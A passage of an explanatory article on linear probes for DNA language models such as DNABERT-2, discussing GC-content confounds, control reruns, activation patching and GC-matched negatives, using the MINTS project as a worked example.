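# Control reruns for linear probes on DNA language models: GC content, position and random labels

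## What a linear probe on a DNA model measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The network itself stays fixed during this training. Probes on networks trained on DNA often predict biological labels well, such as whether a stretch of sequence is a promoter or contains a splice site. Researchers cite these scores as evidence that the network represents promoters or splice sites, but a probe can also score well by detecting a simpler property that correlates with the label, such as the share of G and C in the sequence. A control rerun tests one such alternative explanation by repeating the probing procedure with the inputs, the labels or the test set changed.

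### Promoters, splice sites and DNABERT-2

Computers represent DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each kind of base. GC content is the fraction of letters in a string that are G or C. It varies along the human genome and with what the sequence does.

A promoter is the region around the start of a gene where the cell assembles the machinery that copies the gene into RNA. Some human promoters contain a TATA box, a short motif close to TATAAA. Most do not, and many of those are rich in G and C. Splice sites are the boundaries of introns, the segments that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy. An intron begins at a donor site, which nearly always starts with GT, and ends at an acceptor site, which nearly always ends with AG. Since GT and AG also occur by chance all over the genome, both the cell and a classifier have to use the surrounding bases to identify splice sites.

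So GC content is a much more likely confound for promoters than for splice sites. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) similarly write in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* that promoter classification often depends on overall composition or on patterns spread across the sequence, whereas splice-site prediction requires sensitivity to exact local bases.

A DNA language model is a network that learns from raw genomes as a text model learns from raw text. It is trained to predict hidden parts of a sequence, without biological labels. Most of what follows uses DNABERT-2, which has 117 million parameters and is small by current standards. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained it on 32.49 billion bases from 135 species, hiding 15% of the tokens at a time.

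The model processes DNA as tokens, which Zhou and colleagues built with byte pair encoding. This compression algorithm starts from single letters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring segments in the corpus, adds the merged segment to the vocabulary and repeats. They stopped at 4,096 tokens, after pretraining variants with a smaller and a larger vocabulary. Tokens vary in length and shorten a sequence about fivefold on average, so a 300-base sequence becomes roughly 60 tokens.

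Each token enters the model as a vector of 768 numbers, which is then revised by twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. In every layer, components called attention heads mix information between tokens, and further computations transform each token separately. The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is called its residual activation. Attention alone does not account for token order, so many models add a position vector to each token at the input. DNABERT-2 instead lowers the attention between two tokens as the distance between them grows, so a token's vector at the input depends only on which token it is.

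### The probe, step by step

The researcher first runs the frozen model on every sequence in a labelled dataset and stores the residual activations of one layer, here layer 11, the last. A sequence x with T tokens yields T vectors h₁, …, h_T. Since T differs from sequence to sequence, and a classifier needs inputs of fixed size, the next step is to average:

z(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Averaging the token vectors is called mean pooling. *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, a 2026 research note from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls it the field's default, partly because it guards against overfitting. However, averaging can lose information about which features occur together. Suppose one dimension of the vectors responds to a binding motif and another to a loop in the folded RNA, and a protein binds only where motif and loop coincide. A sequence with the motif inside the loop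 can then have the same average vector as a sequence with the two far apart. Some of this information can survive, because by layer 11 each token's vector already depends on its neighbours. If some layer has computed "motif inside loop" and written the result into a separate dimension, the average will preserve it, but the average cannot recover a combination that no layer computed.

The classifier is a logistic regression. It assigns to each sequence the probability

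p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z(x) + b)))

where w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. Write s = +1 for a positive training example and s = −1 for a negative one. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−s (w · z + b))) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

with the sum running over the training examples. The last term is the regularisation: it penalises large weights, so that the probe does not bend itself around accidents of the training set. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, use this form in one of their experiments with the penalty parameter C, the inverse of λ, fixed at 1.

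A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations. A large network trained on the same activations could work out the label for itself, so a good score would reflect what the new network learned as much as what the original model contained. Fine-tuning retrains the whole model. *MINA*, a preprint that probes frozen DNA encoders for protein-family labels, uses probes because fine-tuning does not reveal what was linearly accessible in the unchanged model. The gap between frozen and fine-tuned scores can be large, but it varies by task. On a three-way splice-site task, Datta and colleagues measured an F1 score (a summary of precision and recall, here out of 100) of about 50 for a small classifier on frozen DNABERT-2 activations, and about 95 after fine-tuning. On promoters the gap was two or three points.

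The last step is to score sequences that the probe was not trained on. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three promoters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-promoters score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The promoter scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, about 0.78. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the researcher need not choose a cut-off, and a badly calibrated probe can still have an excellent AUROC.

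A good part of the literature uses this method and shares any weaknesses it has. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) fits logistic regression to frozen embeddings from 40 genomic models on 100 tasks. *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (2026), a benchmark on gene clusters, similarly combines frozen encoders, mean pooling and linear readouts.

A low probe score is weak evidence that information is missing. Datta and colleagues found that splice-site information was easier to recover from the intermediate layers of a different model, Nucleotide Transformer, than from its last layer. Other pooling methods often improved splice-site scores too, but the scores stayed below those for promoters.

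### Why composition is easy to read

The weakness has a simple mathematical source. Take the average at the input, before layer 0 has done anything. Let f(v) be the share of a sequence's tokens that are of type v, and e(v) the input vector of that type. Then

z₀ = Σ f(v) e(v)

with the sum over the vocabulary. The average is linear in the token frequencies. Token order has vanished completely, and composition is all that remains.

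Now imagine a model whose vocabulary is just the four letters:

z₀ = f(A) e(A) + f(C) e(C) + f(G) e(G) + f(T) e(T)

If the four vectors are linearly independent, there is a direction w with

w · e(G) = w · e(C) = 1 and w · e(A) = w · e(T) = 0

because these are four equations in 768 unknowns. Along that direction the average gives w · z₀ = f(G) + f(C), which is the GC content, exactly. A linear probe that needs GC content to predict its label can therefore have it for free.

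An untrained network would allow the same perfect readout, because four random vectors in 768 dimensions are practically certain to be linearly independent. If GC content predicts the label, a probe on that network will also score well, but its score would not show that the network represents promoters.

For DNABERT-2 the result holds only approximately, for two reasons that come from its vocabulary and a third that comes from its layers. With 4,096 token types and 768 dimensions, the input vectors cannot all be independent. A direction that returned the right number of Gs and Cs for every token would have to satisfy 4,096 equations with 768 unknowns. In general no such direction exists, and a regression finds the best compromise, which will be good if the common tokens fit well. The tokens also differ in length. If token v has ℓ(v) letters, g(v) of them G or C, then the GC content of the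 sequence is

Σ f(v) g(v) / Σ f(v) ℓ(v)

and a ratio of two linear expressions is not itself linear. For a classifier this second obstacle is smaller than it looks. The question whether GC content exceeds some threshold τ is the question whether Σ f(v) (g(v) − τ ℓ(v)) is greater than zero, and that expression is linear again.

After the input layer, attention makes each token's vector depend on its context, so the average vector is no longer a function of token counts alone. Civale and colleagues measured how far it departs from one by fitting a linear map from the frequencies of all 4,096 possible six-letter subsequences to the averaged final-layer activations of five DNA models. On new sequences, the median R² (the share of variance the map explains) was 0.75 for HyenaDNA but only 0.19 for DNABERT-2.

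GC content could still be easy to read from DNABERT-2's average activations, even though six-letter counts explain little of their variance (R² = 0.19). That R² comes from a map that predicts activations from counts, while a probe does the reverse. It is also an average over all 768 dimensions. A probe needs only one direction in that space to read GC content, and the other dimensions may vary for reasons unrelated to the counts. Civale and colleagues also caution that the part the map fails to explain may be noise or a nonlinear function of the same counts, so it need not be biology.

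*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) also gives a reason to expect models to pick up composition early in training. It argues that features tied to a position in the sequence outnumber purely compositional ones by a factor of the sequence length, so compositional ones take less data to learn. It tested HyenaDNA on the UP element, an AT-rich stretch upstream of some bacterial promoters. The consensus version of the element scored 0.63, a random sequence with the same AT content scored 0.62, and a sequence with much less A and T scored 0.54. In that test, the differences in score came almost entirely from composition rather than the identity of the motif. The result covers one model and one bacterial element, so it is only suggestive for DNABERT-2 on human promoters.

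### MINTS and its four scores

The worked example is MINTS (Mechanistic Interpretability for Nucleotide Transformer Sequences), a project that a GitHub user named ArjunCodess published in April 2026. Its numbers come from the README on the *MINTS* page of Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms (2026) lists the repository as created on 12 April and last updated on 20 April, with one star and no forks. The repository also contains a paper, which shows no sign of peer review. One person's eight-hour run is weak evidence for any general claim about DNA models, but it is useful here because the author reports all the controls side by side for the same four tasks, including those with awkward results.

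The author followed the recipe above, running DNABERT-2 on four datasets, storing activations at layers 0, 5 and 11, and training logistic probes on layer 11. The README does not specify the pooling method or the regularisation strength. The stored files have "residual_mean" in their names, which suggests mean pooling, and their size is consistent with one vector per sequence at each layer. For 30,000 sequences, 768-number vectors at three layers would take about 264 MiB, and the largest DNABERT-2 files take up 252 MiB on disk. The task names match those in the benchmark that accompanies *Nucleotide Transformer* (Dalla-Torre, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

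| Task | Training sequences | Test sequences | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 5,062 | 212 | 0.9137 | 0.8349 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 30,000 | 1,372 | 0.9383 | 0.8550 |
| Splice donors | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.8954 | 0.8230 |
| Splice acceptors | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.8847 | 0.8090 |

These scores are good but not spectacular by the standards of the field. The TATA result deserves the least weight because a test set of 212 sequences leaves a lot of room for chance. The README gives a bootstrap confidence interval for each score.

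Another comparison in the README is more worrying. The author ran a 100-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer through the same pipeline, and its probes scored only 0.5695 on donors and 0.5647 on acceptors, not far above guessing. Datta and colleagues used a frozen 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer and obtained F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.86 on tasks with the same names. The models, metrics and pooling all differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but that branch of the code may well have a fault. The author doesn't build on the comparison and warns against generalising from it, but the DNABERT-2 scores come from the same repository.

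The author added the controls later, after feedback from Kiho Park, whose research on the geometry of representations prompted a distinction that the README now draws. A high probe score shows that one can decode the label from the activations, but not that the probe has found a causal biological feature.

### Decodable and used

"DNABERT-2 represents promoters" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is of very different kinds.

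The weakest reading is that the label is decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations predicts it on new sequences. The four AUROCs support this directly, provided that the pipeline works. The activations are a deterministic function of the sequence, so they contain no information about the label that the sequence lacks. The model can only change the format of that information, so that a linear classifier can extract what it could not extract from the raw letters. If the information was already easy to extract from the sequence, the model has contributed nothing of interest.

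A stronger reading is that the activations predict the label better than GC content, genomic position or any other simple summary does. A high score alone cannot establish this, because it has to be compared with the scores of those simple predictors. An AUROC of 0.94 means little if a predictor that uses one number reaches 0.93, while 0.75 would be impressive if every simple predictor scored 0.5. Most of the control reruns are relevant to this reading.

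Probes cannot establish the strongest reading, that the model's own computation depends on the information. Activations may contain a quantity as a by-product that no later step uses, and GC content at the input layer is a good candidate. Probes can also miss information that the model does use. In work on text models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents ten combinations of model and task in which adding a vector to the activations changed the model's behavior, although the standard readouts could not decode the answer. A nonlinear probe decoded it in five of the ten, but no decoder tested worked on the other five.

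To test for use one has to intervene, and the MINTS author did so with activation patching. Take a sequence, make a corrupted copy in which other letters overwrite the motif, and run the model on both. Then run it on the corrupted copy once more, but replace the output of a single attention head with the output the same head had on the clean copy. The measure is

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

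so that 0 means the head made no difference and 1 means that it brought back the whole effect of the motif. Across 327 pairs of TATA-promoter sequences, the best of DNABERT-2's 144 heads (layer 4, head 8) had a mean restoration of 1.40. For splice donors the best head reached 0.55 over 500 pairs.

A value of 1.40 means that the patched run overshoots the clean score. If the clean sequence, with its motif intact, scores 2 and the corrupted one scores 1, the patched run scores 2.4. The author calls this a strong but methodologically sensitive signal. It might mean that the head amplifies the probe's direction in the corrupted context, that some pairs have a very small denominator, or that patching pushes the model into a state that never arises normally.

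Two further doubts seem at least as serious. First, the README implies that the patch restores the probe's score. DNABERT-2 itself has no promoter output; it predicts hidden tokens. So the patch shows, at most, which head carries the motif's influence to the point where the probe is applied. It leaves open whether the model's own predictions depend on that influence. Second, in the one pair that the README describes in detail, the corruption also changes GC content, which the controls are meant to rule out. Replacing TATAAA with GCGCGC destroys the motif, but it also turns six of 300 bases into G or C, raising GC content by two percentage points.

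The author also looked for a single attention head that detects the well-known DNA motif bound by CTCF, a protein that helps fold chromosomes into loops. To count as a motif detector, a head had to meet three criteria: a correlation of at least 0.5 between its raw attention scores and the motif's strength, attention to the motif of at least twice the background level, and a causal effect under patching. Across 51,249 sequences, none of the 144 heads met either of the first two criteria. The highest correlation was 0.30, which explains about 9% of the variance, and the highest ratio of motif attention to background was 1.31.

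This negative result is fair but narrow. It rules out a single-head CTCF detector under those thresholds and has no direct bearing on promoters or splice sites. It also conflicts less than it might seem to with *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models*, a preprint that reports biologically meaningful associations in the attention heads of the original DNABERT and other models. The preprint's method correlates attention with biological annotations, and a head can correlate with an annotation while falling far short of the MINTS thresholds.

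### Which rival explanation each rerun tests

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether DNABERT-2 uses promoter or splice-site information. The controls are meant to distinguish between the two weaker readings. Rerunning the probe for these controls takes little compute because the activations are already on disk, so the researcher only has to fit new logistic regressions, without loading the DNA model again.

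| Control rerun | What changes | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| GC-only probe | The classifier gets GC content and no activations | GC content alone predicts the label |
| GC-matched negatives | The negatives have the same GC distribution as the positives | The probe merely separates GC-rich from GC-poor sequences |
| GC shift | Training and test sequences come from different GC ranges | The probe's rule depends on the GC range of its training data |
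| Position-only probe | The classifier gets genomic coordinates and no sequence | The place in the genome gives the label away |
| Random-label probe | Random labels replace the real ones before training | A faulty pipeline produces high scores whatever the labels |

In MINTS, the splice-site scores hold up much better under the GC controls than the promoter scores do. But GC content is a single number, and the linearity argument covers token frequencies of every kind. A probe could use the frequency of CG pairs, or of any other short sequence, without relying on GC content. A k-mer baseline, a classifier given only the frequencies of all subsequences of some length k, would test for this, but the MINTS control table does not include one.

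## How well GC content alone predicts the label

The GC-only probe's score is the baseline that a probe on DNABERT-2's activations has to beat. That score depends on the label's biology and on the choice of negative examples.

### Why GC content goes with promoters and splice sites

About 41% of the letters in the human genome are G or C. Promoters tend to have a much higher GC content, mainly because of CpG islands. A CpG is a C followed directly by a G. Human cells attach a methyl group to most Cs in this position, and a methylated C readily mutates to T, so the genome has lost most of its CpGs. In CpG islands the Cs stay largely unmethylated, so the CpGs have survived. The classic definition of an island requires at least 200 bases, a GC content above 50%, and more than 60% of the CpGs expected from the frequencies of C and G. Roughly 70% of human promoters are rich in CpGs.

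The link is weaker for splice sites. Exons, the segments that stay in the RNA when the cell cuts out the introns, tend to contain more G and C than the introns around them. Every splice site has an exon on one side, but a typical exon in the middle of a human gene is only about 150 bases long, a quarter of a 600-base window centred on the splice site. If the exon's GC content is ten percentage points higher than that of its surroundings, it raises the window's GC content by only 2.5 points.

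GC content also varies over much longer distances. Chromosomes contain regions of hundreds of thousands of bases, sometimes called isochores, in which GC content is fairly uniform. The GC-rich regions hold more genes, so a window near a gene tends to have above-average GC content even if it contains no exon or promoter.

### Where the negatives come from

These differences help a classifier only if the negatives have a different GC content from the positives. The dataset card for *nucleotide transformer downstream tasks revised* lists the same training and test sizes that MINTS reports for all four tasks, so MINTS very probably used this version of the benchmark.

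Dalla-Torre and colleagues built the promoter dataset from 29,598 human promoters in the Eukaryotic Promoter Database, 3,065 of them with a TATA box. A positive example is a 300-base sequence that contains a promoter, and a negative example is any 300-base sequence from the genome that does not overlap one. For splice sites, they used the GENCODE gene annotation and left out entries that no human had checked. The positives are 600-base sequences with a donor or acceptor in the centre, and the negatives are 600-base sequences that overlap no splice site.

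They then discarded negatives at random until both classes had the same size, reserved chromosomes 20 and 21 for testing, and trained on the rest. Neither step removes the GC confound, because equal numbers of positives and negatives can still have very different GC distributions, and promoters are GC-rich on chromosomes 20 and 21 as well. They don't mention matching the classes by GC content. Most random pieces of the genome lie outside promoters and exons and have a GC content near the genome's average, so a classifier can do well on the promoter tasks by picking the GC-rich sequences.

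According to the dataset card, the negatives are real pieces of the genome, which replaced the randomly generated sequences in an earlier version. That was probably an improvement, since a classifier can learn to spot artificial sequences without learning any biology. But real DNA has its own composition, and Civale and colleagues point out more generally that nucleotide-content biases and short motifs underlie many of the tasks researchers use to assess DNA models.

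Choosing different negatives would change the GC-only baseline, even with the same promoters and model. If all the negatives came from CpG islands that contain no promoter, GC content would predict the label much less well. A GC-only score therefore applies to one dataset, and researchers have to recompute it for each benchmark.

### The GC-only probe, worked through

The researcher computes the GC content of each sequence and fits a logistic regression on this one number, using the same training and test sequences as for the activation probe. The fitted model has one weight and one constant. If the weight is positive, the predicted probability rises with GC content, so the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive sequence has a higher GC content than a randomly chosen negative one.

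Suppose GC content is normally distributed in both classes, with a mean of 0.60 for the positives, a mean of 0.45 for the negatives and a standard deviation of 0.08 in each. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is then also normal, with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.08 × √2 ≈ 0.113. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is greater than zero:

AUROC = Φ(0.15 / 0.113) = Φ(1.33) ≈ 0.91

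where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With d for the distance between the two means in standard deviations, here 0.15 / 0.08 ≈ 1.9, the general formula is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

GC content alone can reach 0.91, although it carries no information about motifs or the order of the letters. A cut-off of 0.525, halfway between the means, would classify about 83% of the sequences correctly. The two classes still overlap considerably, with one positive in six falling below the cut-off.

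In this example, logistic regression makes the best possible use of GC content, because with equal standard deviations the log-odds of being a positive rise linearly with GC content. Each additional percentage point of GC multiplies the odds by about 1.26. In real data the relationship may not be linear. If half the positives had a GC content near 0.35, the other half near 0.55, and all the negatives were around 0.45, GC content would separate the classes well, but a logistic regression on it would score about 0.5. A low GC-only score therefore rules out little more than a rising or falling trend. Adding the square of the GC content, or sorting it into bins, lets the regression fit other patterns with very little extra computation.

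### The floor in MINTS

The README on Ecosyste.ms gives GC-only scores for all four tasks. The table's last column gives the scores of MINTS's probes on the 100-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer.

| Task | DNABERT-2 probe | GC-only probe | Difference | Nucleotide Transformer probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 0.9137 | 0.8956 | 0.0181 | 0.6502 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 0.9383 | 0.9088 | 0.0295 | 0.6976 |
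| Splice donors | 0.8954 | 0.6560 | 0.2394 | 0.5695 |
| Splice acceptors | 0.8847 | 0.6361 | 0.2486 | 0.5647 |

The result for promoters without a TATA box is very close to the worked example. Solving the formula for the difference between class means, with the same standard deviation of 0.08, gives 14 or 15 percentage points of GC on the promoter tasks and 4 or 5 on the splice tasks. These figures are rough because the README reports neither the means nor the spread, but they fit the biology.

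GC content predicts the label almost as well for promoters with a TATA box as for those without one, because the box's six letters can lower the GC content of a 300-letter sequence by at most two percentage points.

For splice sites, the activations clearly add information beyond GC content. GC content alone puts 34% of the donor pairs in the wrong order, while the DNABERT-2 probe does so for 10%. For promoters with a TATA box, the share falls only from 10.4% with GC content alone to 8.6% with the probe. The author draws the same distinction and cautions that for promoters the probe may rely on composition or other signals that correlate with GC.

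The benchmark's own baseline shows a similar pattern. Dalla-Torre and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the raw input tokens and compared it with probes on four versions of Nucleotide Transformer. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On promoters without a TATA box, the raw tokens gave 0.619 and the best model 0.747. On splice acceptors, the raw tokens gave 0.136 and the best model 0.664. This baseline keeps the order of the tokens, so it doesn't test composition alone. GC content may even be harder to beat on promoters without a TATA box, where its AUROC of 0.9088 corresponds to an MCC of about 0.65 under the normal model, slightly above the raw tokens' 0.619.

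### What a small gap does and doesn't mean

Two classifiers can reach similar scores while making different mistakes. For example, one might rank the sequences by GC content and another by motifs, and both might score 0.90. A small gap between the probe's score and the floor, such as the 0.0181 on promoters with a TATA box, therefore doesn't show that the model contributes little.

One way to find out is to combine them. If two signals are independent within each class, their distances add as squares:

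d² = d₁² + d₂²

Two independent signals that score 0.90 each would reach about 0.96 together. If they carried the same information, combining them would leave the score at 0.90. Civale and colleagues test for this kind of overlap by joining a model's activations to the frequencies of six-letter subsequences and checking whether the score improves. The MINTS controls don't include a combined probe.

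The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much signal beyond GC content the promoter probes could have found. The estimate assumes that the probe recovers GC content perfectly from the activations and adds one independent signal. To raise the score from 0.8956 to 0.9137, that signal would need an AUROC of about 0.70 on its own. For promoters without a TATA box it would need 0.78, and for splice donors 0.88. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 near the top of the scale can therefore reflect a moderately strong signal, if the gap is real. With a test set of 212 sequences, the bootstrap intervals are needed to judge whether it is.

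How far to trust this calculation depends on whether GC content is easy to read from DNABERT-2's activations. If so, the small gap is evidence against a strong independent promoter signal, since the probe could have used both and scored much higher. Otherwise, the probe must have reached 0.91 in some other way, and the gap is little guide to how much it found. The first case seems more likely, because composition is almost linear in the average at the input and affects the outputs of DNA models. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* held the motifs of bacterial promoters constant while varying the AT content of the background from 30% to 80%. In every architecture tested, the likelihood that the models assigned to the sequence rose with AT content, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The MINTS author could check whether GC content is easy to read in DNABERT-2 by fitting a linear regression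 that predicts it from the stored activations.

The GC signal also partly reflects promoter biology. Some proteins that help keep promoters active bind specifically to unmethylated CpGs, and the common transcription factor SP1 binds to GGGCGG, so high GC content is partly a consequence of what makes a sequence work as a promoter. A model that used GC content would be using something relevant, although many GC-rich sequences are not promoters. Matching the negatives on GC content removes this biological signal along with the confound.

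The GC-only score is a baseline for the probe to beat, but it doesn't measure how much of the probe's score comes from GC content. When a probe scores well above this baseline, as on the splice tasks, it is using information that GC content doesn't provide, though that information may still be another kind of sequence composition. A score just above the baseline doesn't show whether the probe uses anything beyond GC content.

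### A probe that falls below the floor

All four Nucleotide Transformer probes in MINTS score lower than GC content alone. On promoters without a TATA box, GC content scores 0.9088, while a probe on 512 activations scores 0.6976.

This strengthens the suspicion of a fault in how the code extracted the activations or fitted the probes, though the README reports no such fault and this remains an inference. Nucleotide Transformer divides DNA into tokens of six letters, and the sequence lengths, 300 and 600, are both multiples of six. Nearly every token in these datasets therefore has the same length, unlike DNABERT-2's tokens, and GC content is an exact linear function of the token frequencies. The average has only 512 dimensions for some 4,100 token types, so it can't preserve all the frequencies, but GC content should still survive in a usable form.

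Published results also suggest this. Datta and colleagues found that probes on a frozen Nucleotide Transformer recovered 95% of its fine-tuned performance on promoter tasks. Dalla-Torre and colleagues' probes had an MCC between 0.725 and 0.747 on promoters without a TATA box, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy on a balanced test set. Under the normal model, the MINTS score of 0.6976 corresponds to about 64% accuracy.

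Some of the difference could come from the choice of model, layer and classifier. Dalla-Torre and colleagues probed models with 500 million and 2.5 billion parameters, searched through ten layers of each, and tried small neural networks as well as logistic regression. Their best score never came from the final layer. But the choice of classifier can't explain the whole difference, because their best probe on splice donors was a logistic regression with default settings. None of these choices explains why the MINTS probes do worse than a count of Gs and Cs.

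The README doesn't contain enough detail to locate the fault. The average might include the padding tokens that fill short inputs up to a fixed length, or the regression might have stopped before it converged. Predicting GC content from the stored activations would help narrow this down. If the prediction succeeds, the activations are probably sound and the error arose in fitting the probes. If it fails, the extraction is the more likely cause.

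The project's comparison of tokenization methods depends on these scores. The README reports that DNABERT-2, which uses variable-length tokens, beat Nucleotide Transformer, which uses six-letter tokens, by 0.24 to 0.33 AUROC. If one half of the pipeline is broken, that difference would mostly reflect the fault and wouldn't support even a claim about these two models alone. The DNABERT-2 probes at least score above the floor on every task.

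### Shuffled sequences in LAMBDA

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on bacterial viruses, ranks the two model families in the opposite order from MINTS. It uses linear probes trained to distinguish bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The eventual aim is to find prophages, phage genomes inserted into a bacterial chromosome. On 2,000-base pieces, the probe on DNABERT-2 had an MCC of 0.724 and the probe on a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer had 0.846. On 4,000-base pieces, the scores were 0.734 and 0.924. The task, species and model size all differ from those in MINTS, so this doesn't prove the MINTS comparison wrong, but it makes a general advantage for DNABERT-2's tokens harder to believe.

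LAMBDA also uses a different method to test for GC bias. Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the letters of every test sequence, which keeps the length and GC content but destroys everything that depends on order. They then ran the trained classifiers on the shuffled sequences and scored them against the original labels. A classifier that relied on GC content alone would do as well as before, and one that ignored composition should score an MCC of zero.

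The scores ranged from about 0 to 0.13. DNABERT-2's were 0.101 on the shorter pieces and 0.112 on the longer ones. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that GC content explains only a small fraction of the models' performance. The highest scores in their table are for GENERanno (0.133) and Evo 2 (0.123), although they describe DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer as the most biased in the text.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the test could miss a classifier's reliance on GC content. Shuffled DNA contains no genes and looks like neither a phage nor a bacterium. A classifier could use GC content on real sequences but label anything without recognisable genes as bacterial. It would then give nearly every shuffled sequence the same label, and its MCC would be close to zero even though it relies on GC. An AUROC on the shuffled sequences would be more informative, because it would still reflect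 whether the GC-rich ones scored higher or lower.

The low values may also reflect the task more than the models. Bacterial genomes range from about 25% to 75% GC, and phages tend to resemble their hosts, so GC content is probably a weak predictor of whether a piece of DNA is viral. A GC-only probe on the same pieces would measure how well GC content can predict the label. The shuffling test measures how far a trained classifier follows composition once nothing else is left, so a careful study would run both.

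LAMBDA also indicates that GC content is not the only simple property to control for. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the probing on untrained networks with random weights. On 2,000-base pieces, the probe reached an MCC of 0.603 with the untrained DNABERT-2, compared with 0.724 with the trained model.

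## Matched negatives and shifts in GC content

A researcher can find out how much the activation probe depends on GC content by scoring it on GC-matched negatives, which removes the cue, or by training it in one GC range and testing it in another.

### Building a matched set

Matching needs the positives, a pool of candidate negatives and a tolerance.

1. Compute the GC content of every positive and every candidate.
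2. For each positive, draw a random unused candidate whose GC content differs from the positive's by no more than the tolerance.
3. Discard the positives that have no such candidate, along with all the candidates left over.
4. Check the balance by comparing the GC distributions of the two classes.

Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, built negatives this way for sites of open chromatin, where the DNA is accessible to proteins. They tried tolerances of 2, 5 and 10 percentage points of GC, and enlarged the search to match at least 80% of the positives. The unmatched positives are unlikely to be a random sample. With promoters, they would mostly be the ones richest in GC, because so few other sequences have that much. Existing software can do this kind of sampling, including the tool that Davis, Mu and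 colleagues (2023) present in *matchRanges*.

A matched set passes the balance check if GC content alone scores close to 0.5 on it. If GC content scores much higher, the matching has failed, and the activation probe's score on that set is no evidence against the GC explanation. As with the GC-only baseline, the check is worth repeating with GC content sorted into bins.

How close to 0.5 the score comes depends on the tolerance. Take the earlier worked example, in which the class means are 15 percentage points of GC apart. For a typical positive, candidates become scarcer as GC content rises, so most of those within the tolerance have less GC than the positive. Random draws from a very large pool would then give roughly these results:

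| Tolerance (percentage points) | Average GC deficit of the negatives (percentage points) | GC-only AUROC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |

A tolerance of 10 points would leave much of the confound in place. Krützfeldt and colleagues saw no relevant difference between their three tolerances, but they chose between them by recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. Recall is calculated only from the positives, so it is a poor measure of whether a model mistakes GC-rich background for regulatory DNA. They still adopted the strictest tolerance and warn that insufficient matching biases the models.

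### Nearest neighbours, bins and pairs within bins

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each positive with the unused negative closest to it in GC content, instead of drawing one at random. If matches must fall within a tolerance, this discards the same kinds of sequences as the procedure above. Otherwise it keeps every positive, even when the closest negative has a very different GC content, which does little harm if the pool of negatives is large. *Impact of control selection strategies on GWAS results*, a genetic study of prostate cancer, matched each patient to the four most similar controls from a pool of 208,128 eligible men and checked the balance with quantile plots.

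With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same method changes nothing. It pairs each positive with a different negative, so it uses every negative and the "matched" set is identical to the original.

In binning, the researcher divides the GC range into intervals, keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives in each, and discards the surplus at random. *A Parzen window-based approach*, a study of binding sites in promoters, similarly groups promoter sequences by GC content before drawing its comparison sets. Binning discards all sequences in bins that contain only one class, and small differences in GC content remain within the other bins.

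The within-bin AUROC discards pairs instead of sequences. It compares a positive with a negative only if both fall in the same bin. If bin b has p_b positives, n_b negatives and an AUROC of A_b, then

within-bin AUROC = Σ p_b n_b A_b / Σ p_b n_b

Scoring the probe within bins of GC content needs no random draws, but the bins must be narrow. In the worked example, a classifier using GC content alone would still score about 0.60 within a five-point bin and 0.54 within a two-point bin. The researcher should therefore compare the probe's score with the GC-only score in the same bins.

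Any one-to-one matching inside a balanced dataset is expensive when the classes differ a lot. If d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, the share of positives that can find a partner with nearly the same GC content is

2Φ(−d / 2)

which is about 35% in the worked example. The survivors are the GC-poorer promoters and the GC-richer non-promoters, so the result applies to them and not to promoters in general. Drawing new negatives from the whole genome would keep most of the promoters, but the researcher would then have to run the DNA model on the new sequences. For a quick rerun on stored activations, the within-bin AUROC seems the best choice because it makes the most of a small test set.

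### How the choice of negatives moves the score

The choice of negatives can create a GC difference in the dataset itself. *Recognition of cyanobacteria promoters via Siamese network-based contrastive learning* combined the same 12,566 promoters with four kinds of negatives. The negatives' average GC content was 50% for randomly generated sequences, 43% for pieces of protein-coding genes and 37% for sequences produced by a method called phantom sampling.

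Martínez-García, García-Torres and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide prediction of topoisomerase IIβ binding by architectural factors and chromatin accessibility*, measured how matching the negatives changes a classifier's score. Topoisomerase II beta is an enzyme that cuts and reseals DNA to untangle it, and its binding sites in the mouse genome are richer in GC than average. They trained classifiers to tell 300-base binding sites from other pieces of the genome, using data from liver cells and embryonic fibroblasts.

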